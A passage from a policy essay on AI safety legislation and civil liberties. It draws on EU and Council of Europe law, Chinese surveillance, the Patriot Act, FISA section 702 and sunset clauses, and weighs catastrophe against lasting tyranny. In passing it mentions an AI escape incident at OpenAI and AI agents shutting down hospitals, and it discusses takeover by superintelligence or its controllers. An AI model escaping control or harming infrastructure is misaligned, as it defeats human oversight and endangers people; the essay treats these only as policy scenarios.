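European legislators have limited AI surveillance by law, but have mostly exempted national security. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company runs them. It does apply if the police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement.

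The act is fairly strict with the police. It bars them from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, the police can start at once but must ask for approval within 24 hours.

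The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Governments also don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect international human-rights law and democratic institutions.

| | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
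|---|---|---|
| National defence | Exempt | Exempt |
| National security | Exempt if it is the system's only purpose | States may exempt it, but human-rights law still applies |
| Ordinary policing | Covered, with specific bans | Covered by general principles |
| Enforcement | Regulators and fines | Mainly reports to the other member states |

The convention's condition adds little, because states already owed those duties. The AI Act doesn't remove them. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state intercepting communications in bulk must have independent approval at the start and independent review afterwards. European intelligence agencies therefore face legal limits even though the AI Act's specific bans don't apply to them.

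It makes sense to treat these agencies differently, because publishing their methods would help the people they watch. This justifies secret review by a judge with clearance, but not exempting them from review. A broad exemption also gives officials a reason to describe a protest as a security matter, which is how James Ball's scenario begins.

### Strict rules and state surveillance in China

China has some of the world's strictest rules for AI companies. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values". Since June 2025, separate rules have restricted how businesses use face recognition.

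Chinese police run one of the world's largest camera networks. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police used in Xinjiang, where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app's designers had told officers to investigate people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more face-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software. The study is much better evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government stay in power than a hypothetical scenario is, although it comes from a country where the police already faced few legal limits.

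China shows that strict rules for companies can coexist with almost unlimited surveillance by the state. It is a poor example of safety rules causing tyranny, because the Communist Party had ruled for more than seventy years before it regulated chatbots. But Chinese officials check a chatbot's politics as part of its approval, so the fear that a licence would become a tool of censorship is realistic.

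### Putting the limits in law

Patel concludes that the limits have to come from laws and shared norms, since a few brave companies can't hold out forever. The proportionality test helps because it applies to the government's own use of AI as well as to rules on developers. An agency would have to show that searching the records it has bought on everyone finds criminals whom a warrant for one person's records would miss.

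The United States has mostly relied on policy to keep humans in control of the use of force. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. A statute could require a named officer to approve each strike on a person and keep a record for later investigators. A person could then still refuse a strike, as long as the officer had enough time and information to judge it.

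Congress could also write Anthropic's two refusals into law. That would meet Luckey's objection, because elected legislators would set the limit, and the Pentagon couldn't easily complain about losing uses it says it has no interest in. The law would still be difficult to draft. A ban on autonomous weapons would have to exempt the automatic defences that ships need against missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to react. A ban on mass surveillance would need to say how many people's records an agency may search without a warrant, and whether records it has bought count towards that number.

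## Predicting whether an emergency power will spread, and writing its limits

Congress could write Anthropic's two refusals into law, and ten years later officials might have interpreted them so narrowly that they had little effect, or a new emergency might have led to exceptions. The same could happen to limits on inspecting data centres or switching off models. Anyone judging an AI law therefore has to predict how officials will use it after the emergency has ended and the legislators who wrote it have left office. The history of earlier emergency powers helps with this prediction, provided it includes powers that ended as well as those that grew.

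### The ratchet hypothesis

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows like a ratchet. The state takes on new powers in a war or depression and gives up only some of them afterwards. It stays larger than it would have been without the crisis, and the next expansion starts from that larger size.

The Second World War loosely fits this pattern. Federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of the American economy in 1940 to over 40 per cent in 1944, then fell to about 11 per cent by 1948. But employers still deduct income tax from wages, a method Congress adopted in 1943 to pay for the war. A power can also lie unused until the next crisis. In March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt cited a 1917 law on trading with the enemy to close every American bank.

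Higgs thought the main cause was a change in people's ideas, since those who have lived with a power stop finding it strange. Four more practical mechanisms also matter:

- Broad wording allows officials to apply a law to cases nobody discussed when it passed.
- Secret interpretation lets a power grow without anyone outside the government noticing.
- Once an agency holds data for one purpose, other officials ask to use them for another.
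- Agencies build staff, budgets and routines around a power, then lobby to keep it.

The hypothesis is hard to test, because nobody knows how large the American government would have become without its wars. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, and its government still grew because voters wanted pensions and health care. The four mechanisms are more useful for judging a single law, because a reader can look for each of them in the law's text.

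### A chemical-weapons charge in Pennsylvania

In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her husband had made her closest friend pregnant. Over the following months she put toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, letterbox and front door at least 24 times. The friend usually noticed them, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

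The law covered any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, unless its owner had a peaceful purpose. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Bond's conviction because Congress had not clearly said that the law covered local assaults. The Chief Justice wrote that, on the government's reading, a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. The ruling came seven years after Bond's arrest, and she had already served her sentence.

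Congress had a good reason for the broad definition, which came from the treaty and has to cover poisons nobody has invented yet. A law on future AI models has the same difficulty. One solution is to define the technology broadly but apply the severe penalties only when the harm reaches a minimum level.

Section 213 of the Patriot Act, the counter-terrorism law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, lets investigators search a home and tell the owner later. In the year to September 2013, federal courts counted 11,129 requests for such warrants or for extensions of them. Only 51 concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs. The other uses were legal because section 213 covers any federal crime, although the public had heard it defended as a measure against terrorists.

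### Telephone records and a secret interpretation

Before 2001 the FBI could use foreign-intelligence law to demand records from only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car-rental firms, and needed specific facts suggesting that the person the records concerned was a foreign agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act extended this power to "any tangible things" from anyone. From 2006 the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an authorised investigation.

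That May the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, accepted that nearly all of a telephone company's call records were relevant, because the NSA needed the whole set to find the few that mattered. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. Between them, more than a dozen judges renewed the orders over thirty times. The court didn't write an opinion explaining why the records were relevant until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme.

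An analyst started from a suspicious number and could follow its contacts for three steps. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, worked out how far that reached in its January 2014 report on the programme. If each number has 75 new contacts, the third step alone brings in

75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers.

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. Three of the five members concluded that section 215 had never authorised the programme.

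Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 and let the NSA request records of a suspect's contacts from the telephone companies. The board reported in February 2020 that this smaller programme had cost about US$100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Two gave the FBI new information, and one of those led to an investigation. The NSA had shut the programme down in early 2019, after companies sent it records it wasn't entitled to. That August the administration still asked Congress to renew the authority permanently.

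### Contact tracing and a murder inquiry

In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, an app that recorded which phones had been near each other. Ministers promised to use the data only for tracing Covid infections, and nearly 80 per cent of residents joined. In January 2021 a minister told Parliament that the police could demand the data under the ordinary criminal procedure code. The police had already done so in a murder case, reportedly without finding anything useful. The ministers had made their promise without checking it against a law already in force. Parliament then allowed the police to obtain the data only when investigating seven kinds of serious crime.

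In 2020 Australia passed a federal statute that made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use data from the federal government's tracing app for anything except contact tracing. Western Australia's separate check-in app had no such statute, and the state's police obtained its data for two investigations, one of them into the murder of a motorcycle-gang leader. The state then banned the practice. Legal bans don't always prevent misuse, however. In late 2021 police in the German city of Mainz got restaurant visitors' details from another check-in app although federal law forbade it, and prosecutors had to apologise. The police couldn't have done the same with Germany's official warning app, because it kept people's contacts on their own phones and had no central list to request.

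### FBI searches under section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect overseas foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each target. Americans' messages to those foreigners end up in the same database, and the FBI can search it for the Americans' names without going to a judge. According to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a surveillance-court opinion of April 2022 reported more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

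The number of searches has since fallen sharply. The FBI made 119,383 searches for Americans' information in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The later figures, and those for foreign targets, come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026).

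| Year | FBI searches for Americans (year to November) | Foreign targets (calendar year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 57,094 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 291,824 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 349,823 |

In April 2024 Congress required a written justification and a supervisor's or lawyer's approval for each search, and an audit of every search within 180 days. It also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. House Judiciary chairman Jim Jordan, who voted against the law, said this year that its 56 reforms had made "a huge difference", according to Holland & Knight (2026). But searches had already halved before the law passed, so the law can't be the only cause of the decline. Other causes probably include earlier changes inside the FBI and officials' knowledge that Congress would soon vote on renewal.

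The counts could also be too high or too low. If the FBI runs 50 searches as a batch and only one concerns an American, it counts all 50. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* cites press reports of an unpublished court ruling that agencies had used filtering tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search. If so, those searches were neither counted nor audited.

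The same 2024 law that tightened the rules on the FBI's searches also widened section 702. It added the international drug trade to the permitted subjects and required many more businesses with access to communications equipment to hand over data. The number of foreign targets rose by 30 per cent in two years. Anyone who looked only at the FBI's searches would have missed this expansion.

### The lapse of June 2026

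The 2024 law was due to end in April 2026. After renewals of five years and 18 months failed, Congress extended it to 30 April (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). Congress then passed a 45-day extension, which the House approved by 261 votes to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected a further three-week extension, and section 702 expired the next day. Locke Step explains that Democrats opposed any extension while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting director of national intelligence. Nineteen Republicans voted no because the bill had no warrant requirement.

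The collection continued anyway. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the transition rules, existing court orders remain valid until they expire. The surveillance court had approved a year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found little urgency in Congress a month after the lapse. By 18 November, negotiators hadn't decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill.

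Supporters have a strong case for renewal. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes a warning from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that losing it would "significantly impair U.S. security". Outsiders have partly confirmed its value. In July 2014 the oversight board that had found little value in the telephone records identified about thirty cases in which section 702 had first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot.

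This dependence makes the power very hard to remove, whether or not its benefits still outweigh its harms. The new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. This doesn't prove that the country can do without section 702, because companies still had to obey orders issued before the lapse.

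### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared periods with and without a declared state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, using an index of democracy from the V-Dem Institute to measure decline. Democracies were 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency.

That is a relative figure. If the chance of decline were 4 per cent in a normal year, it would be 7 per cent in an emergency year, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

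The study also can't establish that emergencies cause the decline. A war or an economic collapse can bring both, and a leader who already wants to dismantle democracy has a reason to declare an emergency. Suppose that one government in ten is of this kind and succeeds in 20 per cent of years, whether or not it has declared an emergency. Democracy declines under the other nine in 2 per cent of years. The first kind declares an emergency in a quarter of all years, and the others in a tenth. Then

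- in emergency years, 22 per cent of governments are would-be autocrats, and the average chance of decline is 5.9 per cent
- in other years, 8 per cent are, and the average chance is 3.5 per cent.

In this example, decline is 68 per cent more likely in an emergency even though emergencies do no harm. Lührmann and Rooney controlled for other likely causes, but they couldn't control for a leader's private intentions, which no data set records. Even if intent explained their whole result, the result would still matter to a legislator, because a bad leader would find the power useful and nobody can be sure who will hold it next. But an AI safety law is much narrower than a state of emergency, so their 75 per cent figure doesn't apply to it.

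### Powers that ended

Section 215 itself expired in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different renewals and never reconciled them. Demands for business records went back to the narrower rules from before 2001, except in investigations that had already begun. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 let officials detain people who might be infectious. Prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under the act and found all of them wrong. Most of the act's temporary powers ended on schedule in March 2022. Singapore closed TraceTogether in 2023 and deleted the data, apart from the records in the murder case.

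France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Within weeks, the police had used it to put 24 climate activists under house arrest. Parliament extended the emergency six times, then ended it in 2017 after copying milder versions of several of its powers into ordinary law, which it made permanent in 2021.

The powers that ended differed from those that stayed in several ways. Lockdowns affected nearly everyone, including legislators' supporters, so pressure to lift them was constant. The telephone programme ran for seven years while hardly anyone knew about it, but Congress ended its bulk collection within two years of the leak. The programme also had few defenders left once auditors had shown how little it produced, whereas the agencies could point to results from section 702. Telephone companies kept their own records, so investigators could still get what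 they needed with a narrower request.

The pandemic also had a recognisable end, because governments could count hospital patients. Nobody can say when terrorism is over, and the danger from AI is more like terrorism, so a power that lasts "until AI is safe" has no end date. These differences are only rough guides, because there are so few cases and none were chosen at random. They suggest that a power is most likely to last if it is secret, useful and aimed at an open-ended danger. A classified programme for monitoring AI fits that description fairly well.

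### Seven safeguards and the evidence for them

In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, the legal scholar Ferguson (2021) proposes that legislators assume officials will abuse a surveillance power and design checks against that abuse. He prefers this both to trusting the police and to banning every new technology. His approach also suits AI laws, since a safety agency that legislators expect to be careful may turn out to be vindictive.

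A narrow definition is the simplest safeguard. Bond spent years in prison because of a broad one, and the word "relevant" let the NSA collect telephone records in bulk. In 2015 Congress required each request for these records to begin with a specific term, such as one person's number. This limited whose records the NSA could start from but not how many it received. In 2018 it had 11 targets and took in 434 million records, counting duplicates. An AI law should therefore limit how many people a search may reach as well as what can trigger it.

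Purpose limits on data work better when a statute sets them before collection starts, as the two Australian apps show, and better still when there is no central store. A statute for a chip registry would let officials use the entries only to enforce the limit on computing, and would bar courts from admitting them as evidence of other offences. It should also prohibit officials from buying the same data from brokers.

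Court approval has a mixed record. The surveillance court repeatedly approved the telephone programme, partly because it heard only the government's lawyers. But in February 2025, according to ODNI, it refused the agencies' first application to use section 702 against the drug trade because their rules didn't protect Americans as strictly as the law required. It approved a corrected version in April. Judges are most useful when the statute gives them a definite standard and somebody argues the other side. A 2024 proposal to require a warrant before searching for Americans' messages failed on a tied House vote, 212 to 212.

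If officials must publish their interpretations, outsiders can object before a programme has run for years. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the telephone programme, warned in 2011 that the public would be "stunned" by the secret reading of the Patriot Act, but he couldn't disclose that reading. The 2024 reforms set a 180-day deadline for reviewing whether important surveillance-court opinions can be made public, but the court's order of March 2026 was still secret in early December. An AI law could add a stronger incentive to publish by providing that any interpretation extending the law to new models or people is invalid until officials publish that interpretation.

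Independent auditors can find out whether a power works, a question judges seldom ask. In 2013 officials said surveillance had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots. The oversight board checked the secret files and came to very different conclusions about the two surveillance programmes involved. But auditors need secure jobs to stay independent. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the board's members, which left it without a quorum. Homeland Security Newswire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) argues that the government has deliberately disabled its overseers, so nobody can verify its claims of good conduct. A better design would give auditors fixed terms, let Congress appoint some of them, and suspend the power if their seats stay empty.

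### How well sunset clauses work

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The Patriot Act had one for 16 of its provisions, including section 215, which Congress extended nine times.

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| December 2005 | Passed two short extensions, then made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent and kept section 215 until the end of 2009 |
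| December 2009 | Added two months in a defence spending bill, then a year |
| February 2011 | Added three months, then four years |
| June 2015 | Missed the deadline by a day, then banned bulk collection and renewed the rest |
| December 2019 | Added three months in a temporary spending bill |
| March 2020 | Failed to agree, so section 215 expired |

Most of these votes changed little. The 2015 vote was an exception because by then the public knew about the programme, an auditor had found it nearly useless and an appeals court had declared it illegal. A sunset clause gives critics a date on which to use such evidence, but they need to have it first. Similarly, Congress's amendments to section 702 have generally come when it renewed the section, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*.

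An expiry date alone is a weak limit. If a law comes up for renewal every four years and Congress renews it nine times out of ten, it lasts 40 years on average. Holding the vote every two years would cut that to 20, but only if legislators took each vote as seriously as before.

Legislators often avoid a separate vote on a renewal by attaching it to a bill they feel they have to pass. More than two dozen civil-society groups asked Congress in November to keep section 702 out of the defence bill for this reason, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. A statute can require a separate vote, but a later Congress can set the requirement aside.

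Sunset clauses can also end a safeguard by accident. The federal programme that inspected anti-terrorism security at about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Section 702 lapsed partly because of a quarrel over an appointment. An AI law should therefore set expiry dates for the government's intrusive powers, such as searching customer records or halting a model without a hearing, but not for companies' ordinary duties to test models and report incidents. When a power expires, the government should also delete the data it gathered under that power.

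### Appeal and compensation

The San Diego taxi driver couldn't challenge the telephone programme at his trial because he learned about it only afterwards. In 2020 an appeals court agreed that the collection had been illegal but upheld his conviction because the records hadn't affected the evidence against him. Compensation can also come very late. The United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during the Second World War. In a 1988 law, Congress apologised and granted each survivor US$20,000.

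An AI developer would know at once that officials had halted its model, so a right of appeal would be more useful to it than to the taxi driver. If the halt proved unjustified, the law could require the agency to pay part of the loss from its own budget. This would discourage officials from prolonging a false alarm like the one over Fable. It might also make them too reluctant to halt a dangerous model, because their agency would pay for wrongful halts but not for the damage from a model it had left running. Capping the payment and excluding the first few days of a halt would reduce that problem. Customers whose private data officials had misused should get a fixed sum without having to prove a financial loss.

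### Forty-five days and the next incident

President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the 11 September attacks. The Justice Department had sent Congress its proposals within about a week of the attacks, including several that Congress had previously refused. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a version with more safeguards, but the House leadership replaced it with another text that few members had time to read. The final bill passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1. It kept one important safeguard, the sunset clause, because members of the House insisted on it.

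Some advocates of AI regulation expect a similar moment. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, argued after the November elections that Congress may need another "warning shot" before it passes strong rules over the president's veto. It wants people to draft good legislation now, while they can still think carefully. It predicts that after a severe incident the public will be furious, and that the slogan will probably be "Ban superintelligence". It also expects that most of the legislators involved will know little about AI, and that hurting AI companies may become popular for its own sake.

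The history of the Patriot Act supports this advice, since Congress used proposals that had already been drafted. But it is also a warning, because the Justice Department's draft was ready in advance too. A crisis gives the owner of a finished bill a chance to pass clauses that have little to do with the event. 80,000 Hours also recommends using bills that Congress has to pass, such as the defence bill, to get AI measures past a veto. The civil-liberties groups object to the same method for section 702. Anyone who considers it unfair for surveillance should also have doubts about using it for AI safety.

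Early drafting is safer if the drafts are public and opponents of the law help to write its limits. Drafters can also say in advance which kind of incident would justify which power. An escape like the one at OpenAI would call for containment rules and prompt reports, and an attack by criminals using a published model might justify restricting the release of model weights, but neither would justify searching home computers.

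Suppose instead that AI agents shut down several hospitals and Congress passes a bill in 45 days. The bill lets officials inspect "any computing facility", demand "relevant" customer records and halt any model that "threatens security". It could set off all four ratchet mechanisms. A laptop might count as a computing facility, and a secret ruling might find every cloud customer's records relevant. The tax authorities would ask for the data, and within a few years a new office would depend on the power for its budget.

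A version with limits could be ready just as quickly if somebody had written it beforehand. It would cover data centres above a stated size and records of customers near a compute threshold. A halt would require a listed danger and, to continue beyond a few days, an independent panel's approval. The powers would end after two years unless Congress voted to renew them, and Congress would have an auditor's report to read before the vote.

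### A checklist for an AI law

| Question | A good answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What harm does it cover? | A list of dangers with minimum numbers | "Threats to security" or "and other risks" |
| Whom does it reach? | Named kinds of company above a threshold, with a cap on searches | Anyone who holds "relevant" records |
| Does it fit the incident? | Each power would have helped to prevent or contain it | Old requests that officials have added |
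| Who can use the data? | One agency, for one purpose, with penalties for misuse | A minister's promise, or silence about the police |
| Where are the data? | With the companies, for a limited time | In a permanent central store |
| Who approves its use? | A judge or panel that hears both sides | The agency's own staff |
| Can the public read the rules as officials apply them? | New interpretations have no force until officials publish them | Classified guidance |
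| Who checks results? | Auditors with fixed terms who measure benefits and abuses | Auditors whom the president can dismiss |
| When does it end? | Intrusive powers expire within a few years, after an audit and a separate vote | "Until the danger has passed" |
| What happens to existing orders and data then? | Orders stop soon and the agency deletes the data | Old orders run on and the data stay |
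| What can a wronged person do? | Get notice, a quick appeal and compensation | Sue without access to the evidence |
| Would its supporters trust their worst opponent with it? | Yes, because the limits would still bind | Only if the right people stay in office |

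## Weighing the risk of catastrophe against the risk of lasting tyranny

Even a carefully limited AI law leaves some chance that a later government will use the law's powers to make itself impossible to remove. The last step of the proportionality test is to weigh that chance against the danger the law reduces.

Governments usually weigh such risks with cost-benefit analysis, which works well when they can learn from mistakes. If officials set a speed limit too high, they can count the deaths and lower it the next year. Nobody can correct a mistake after human extinction, or under a tyranny that never ends. Neither has happened before, so analysts have no record from which to estimate their likelihood. The losses are also so large that a tiny change in an estimated probability can reverse the conclusion of the analysis.

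### Posner's calculations

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and leading figure in the economic analysis of law, applied cost-benefit analysis to such dangers anyway in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). As Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, Posner divides a country's yearly spending on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right. If the disaster is more likely than that, the country should do more.

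For the worst bioterrorist attack, Posner assumed 100 million American deaths, valued them at $7 million each, and rounded the total up to $1 quadrillion to cover other harm. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year on prevention, which would be the right amount if the chance of such an attack were 2 in a million a year. Parson guessed that the chance was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year, which would mean the country was spending far too little.

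But preventing bioterrorism depends mainly on things other than money. The proposals Posner had to judge included more police powers, closer control of scientists and wider limits on civil liberties. He couldn't put a price on these, so he dropped the calculation and relied on his own sense that civil libertarians exaggerate the harm. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of the book, he suggests that lawyers who exaggerate it may even be making a catastrophe more likely.

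Parson adds a better argument for Posner's side: a catastrophic attack would surely lead to much harsher restrictions than anyone proposes beforehand, so people who care about liberty have their own reason to prevent one. But Parson also notes that the advocates of security have not shown that they respect civil liberties, and he doubts that anyone can be trusted to make the trade fairly. TeachPrivacy, reviewing a book by Posner on terrorism and rights, objects that his analysis always seems to favour restricting rights. It points out that most civil libertarians aren't absolutists and do the same weighing with a lower estimate of the danger. A libertarian reply in Mises Daily calls the state itself the greatest catastrophe.

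Another of Posner's examples shows how much depends on the estimates. Some physicists had considered the remote possibility that a particle collider in New York would destroy the Earth. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion and put the chance at 1 in 10 million a year, which gave the collider a net loss of about $100 million. If he had used a European team's upper limit of 1 in 500 million, he would have found a net benefit of about $390 million. His $600 trillion was also low, because he valued each life at only $50,000. Parson estimates that a more usual value would be 40 to 100 times higher.

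*The economics of catastrophe* (Marginal Revolution, 2004) quotes a reviewer who thought people could settle such differences only through political negotiation, whereas Posner wanted a "science court" of experts. The reviewer has a point, because an expert in physics has no special knowledge of what a life or a liberty is worth.

### Why totalitarian regimes fell

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, examined the risk of lasting tyranny in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to remake human behaviour through an official ideology and police terror. In the twentieth century they killed more than 100 million civilians, but the worst of them lasted only a few decades. Caplan concludes that this was mostly luck, not because such governments were bound to fail.

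The Nazis lost power only because they lost a war, and Hitler faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their regimes were most secure while millions were starving, and reform came later, when conditions were better, because new leaders were no longer willing to accept the deaths. Caplan thinks these leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this from its future leaders by cutting itself off from the world, but then it stagnates, and its rivals may eventually become strong enough to remove it.

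New technology could solve the problem of succession. Caplan suggests that a dictator might live much longer, or use brain scans to find officials who secretly doubt the ideology. 80,000 Hours adds that a dictator could leave an AI system in charge of the army and the police, with instructions to pursue the same goals indefinitely. A world government would solve the other problem, because no freer country would remain to compare with or to fall behind.

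Caplan expects better surveillance of ordinary people to make much less difference. Soviet leaders after Stalin kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and cameras would not have revealed which of their own colleagues were losing faith. If he is right, a world authority over computing is a greater danger than a national agency with more intrusive inspectors. But he wrote in 2008, and an AI system that reads everything an official writes might identify doubters without a brain scan.

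He also estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
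| Only one country is left | 25% |

Caplan admits these are guesses, and he has few cases to draw on, since the Soviet bloc collapsed more or less as a unit. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of lasting totalitarianism below 1 per cent over roughly the next century. The two estimates are closer than they look, because Caplan's 5 per cent, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 0.5 per cent a century.

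Caplan worries most that exaggerated fears of doom will persuade people to accept a world government. He concedes that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without drastic action. But he thinks history shows that inaction is underrated, and gives the example of countries that did nothing about poverty and became rich anyway. This is weak evidence about AI, because those countries could have changed their policy at any time if it had failed.

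### Chips and uranium

thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, makes a similar argument about AI chips. Supporters of a slowdown often say that the world can either accept an enormous risk or put up with a harmless delay. The essay's author, who advised the US government on chip export controls, replies that this depends on how governments enforce the delay. Whoever controlled the world's computing would have great power, and might manage to keep it permanently at a time when many democracies are weakening. The result could be worse than extinction if it involved vast suffering.

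The essay argues that chips are harder to monitor selectively than uranium, although people who favour strict controls often compare the two. Uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch power stations without watching everyone who uses the electricity. Chips have thousands of uses. The author spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous ones while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

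This is a good objection to controls that depend on what each user is doing. It is weaker against a cap on very large training runs, because inspectors can ignore small clusters as long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips. The essay's author accepts some export controls and customer checks but opposes a regime severe enough to control the whole supply. He or she thinks such severe measures are probably much more dangerous than what they would prevent, but gives no probabilities.

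### A break-even calculation

Invented numbers show what someone has to believe to support such a measure. Suppose it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent but raises the chance of lasting tyranny from 2 to 5 per cent. Let *C* be how bad the catastrophe would be and *T* how bad the tyranny would be. Ignoring all other costs, the measure is worthwhile if

0.04 × *C* > 0.03 × *T*, or *T* / *C* < 4/3.

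Anyone who thinks tyranny is less than one and a third times as bad as catastrophe should support the measure. If the measure cuts the chance of catastrophe by only one point, from 10 to 9 per cent, they should support it only if they think tyranny is less than a third as bad as catastrophe.

The table gives the limit for other inputs. The measure is worthwhile only if *T* / *C* is below the number shown.

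| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Tyranny up 0.5 points | Up 1 point | Up 3 points | Up 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4 points | 8 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 8 points | 16 | 8 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

The limits range from about 1/6 to 16, and nobody has good enough evidence to rule out most of the entries in the table. Two people who agree that tyranny and extinction are equally bad could still reach opposite conclusions because one expects the measure to work slightly better than the other does.

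People who care mainly about those alive today and people who care mainly about future generations may disagree about whether lasting tyranny would be as bad as extinction. About three-quarters of Cambodia's population survived the Khmer Rouge, so for people alive today even an extremely brutal regime would probably be less bad than extinction. For future generations, the comparison depends on how long the tyranny would last. If it had a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, it would last a century on average, which is a short time in a future of a million years. If it could never fall, it might be as bad as extinction or worse. A permanent tyranny could easily be worse than a catastrophe from which people recover.

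The calculation is still useful because it makes people state their assumptions. An official who wants a world authority over chips should have to say how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and an opponent who says it would lead to tyranny should have to say how much it would raise that risk.

### Measures that might lower both risks

The calculation also assumes that reducing one risk raises the other, which may be false, partly because of Parson's point about harsh restrictions after an attack. Suppose that one catastrophe in five would leave the survivors under a lasting tyranny. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points would then also cut the chance of tyranny by 0.8 points, so the net rise in the chance of tyranny would be 2.2 points instead of three. The limit on *T* / *C* would rise from 1.33 to about 1.8.

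A more radical argument is that superintelligence would end liberal democracy even if it did what its owners wanted. Democracy depends on a rough balance of power in which no person or group can defeat everyone else. If the head of a government laboratory that built the first superintelligence tried to seize power, the president could send the army, but the system could defeat it. Congress would have even less chance of enforcing an order. Elections would continue only as long as whoever controlled the system allowed them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI itself.

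If this is right, slowing AI development could reduce both risks. Suppose the chance of tyranny without the measure is 12 per cent, and 10 of those points come from the risk that people use superintelligence to seize power. If the measure halves those 10 points and its enforcement adds three, the chance of tyranny falls to 10 per cent. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 10 to 6 per cent, so the measure is worthwhile however bad tyranny is. The measure reduces both risks as long as it removes more than the three points its enforcement adds.

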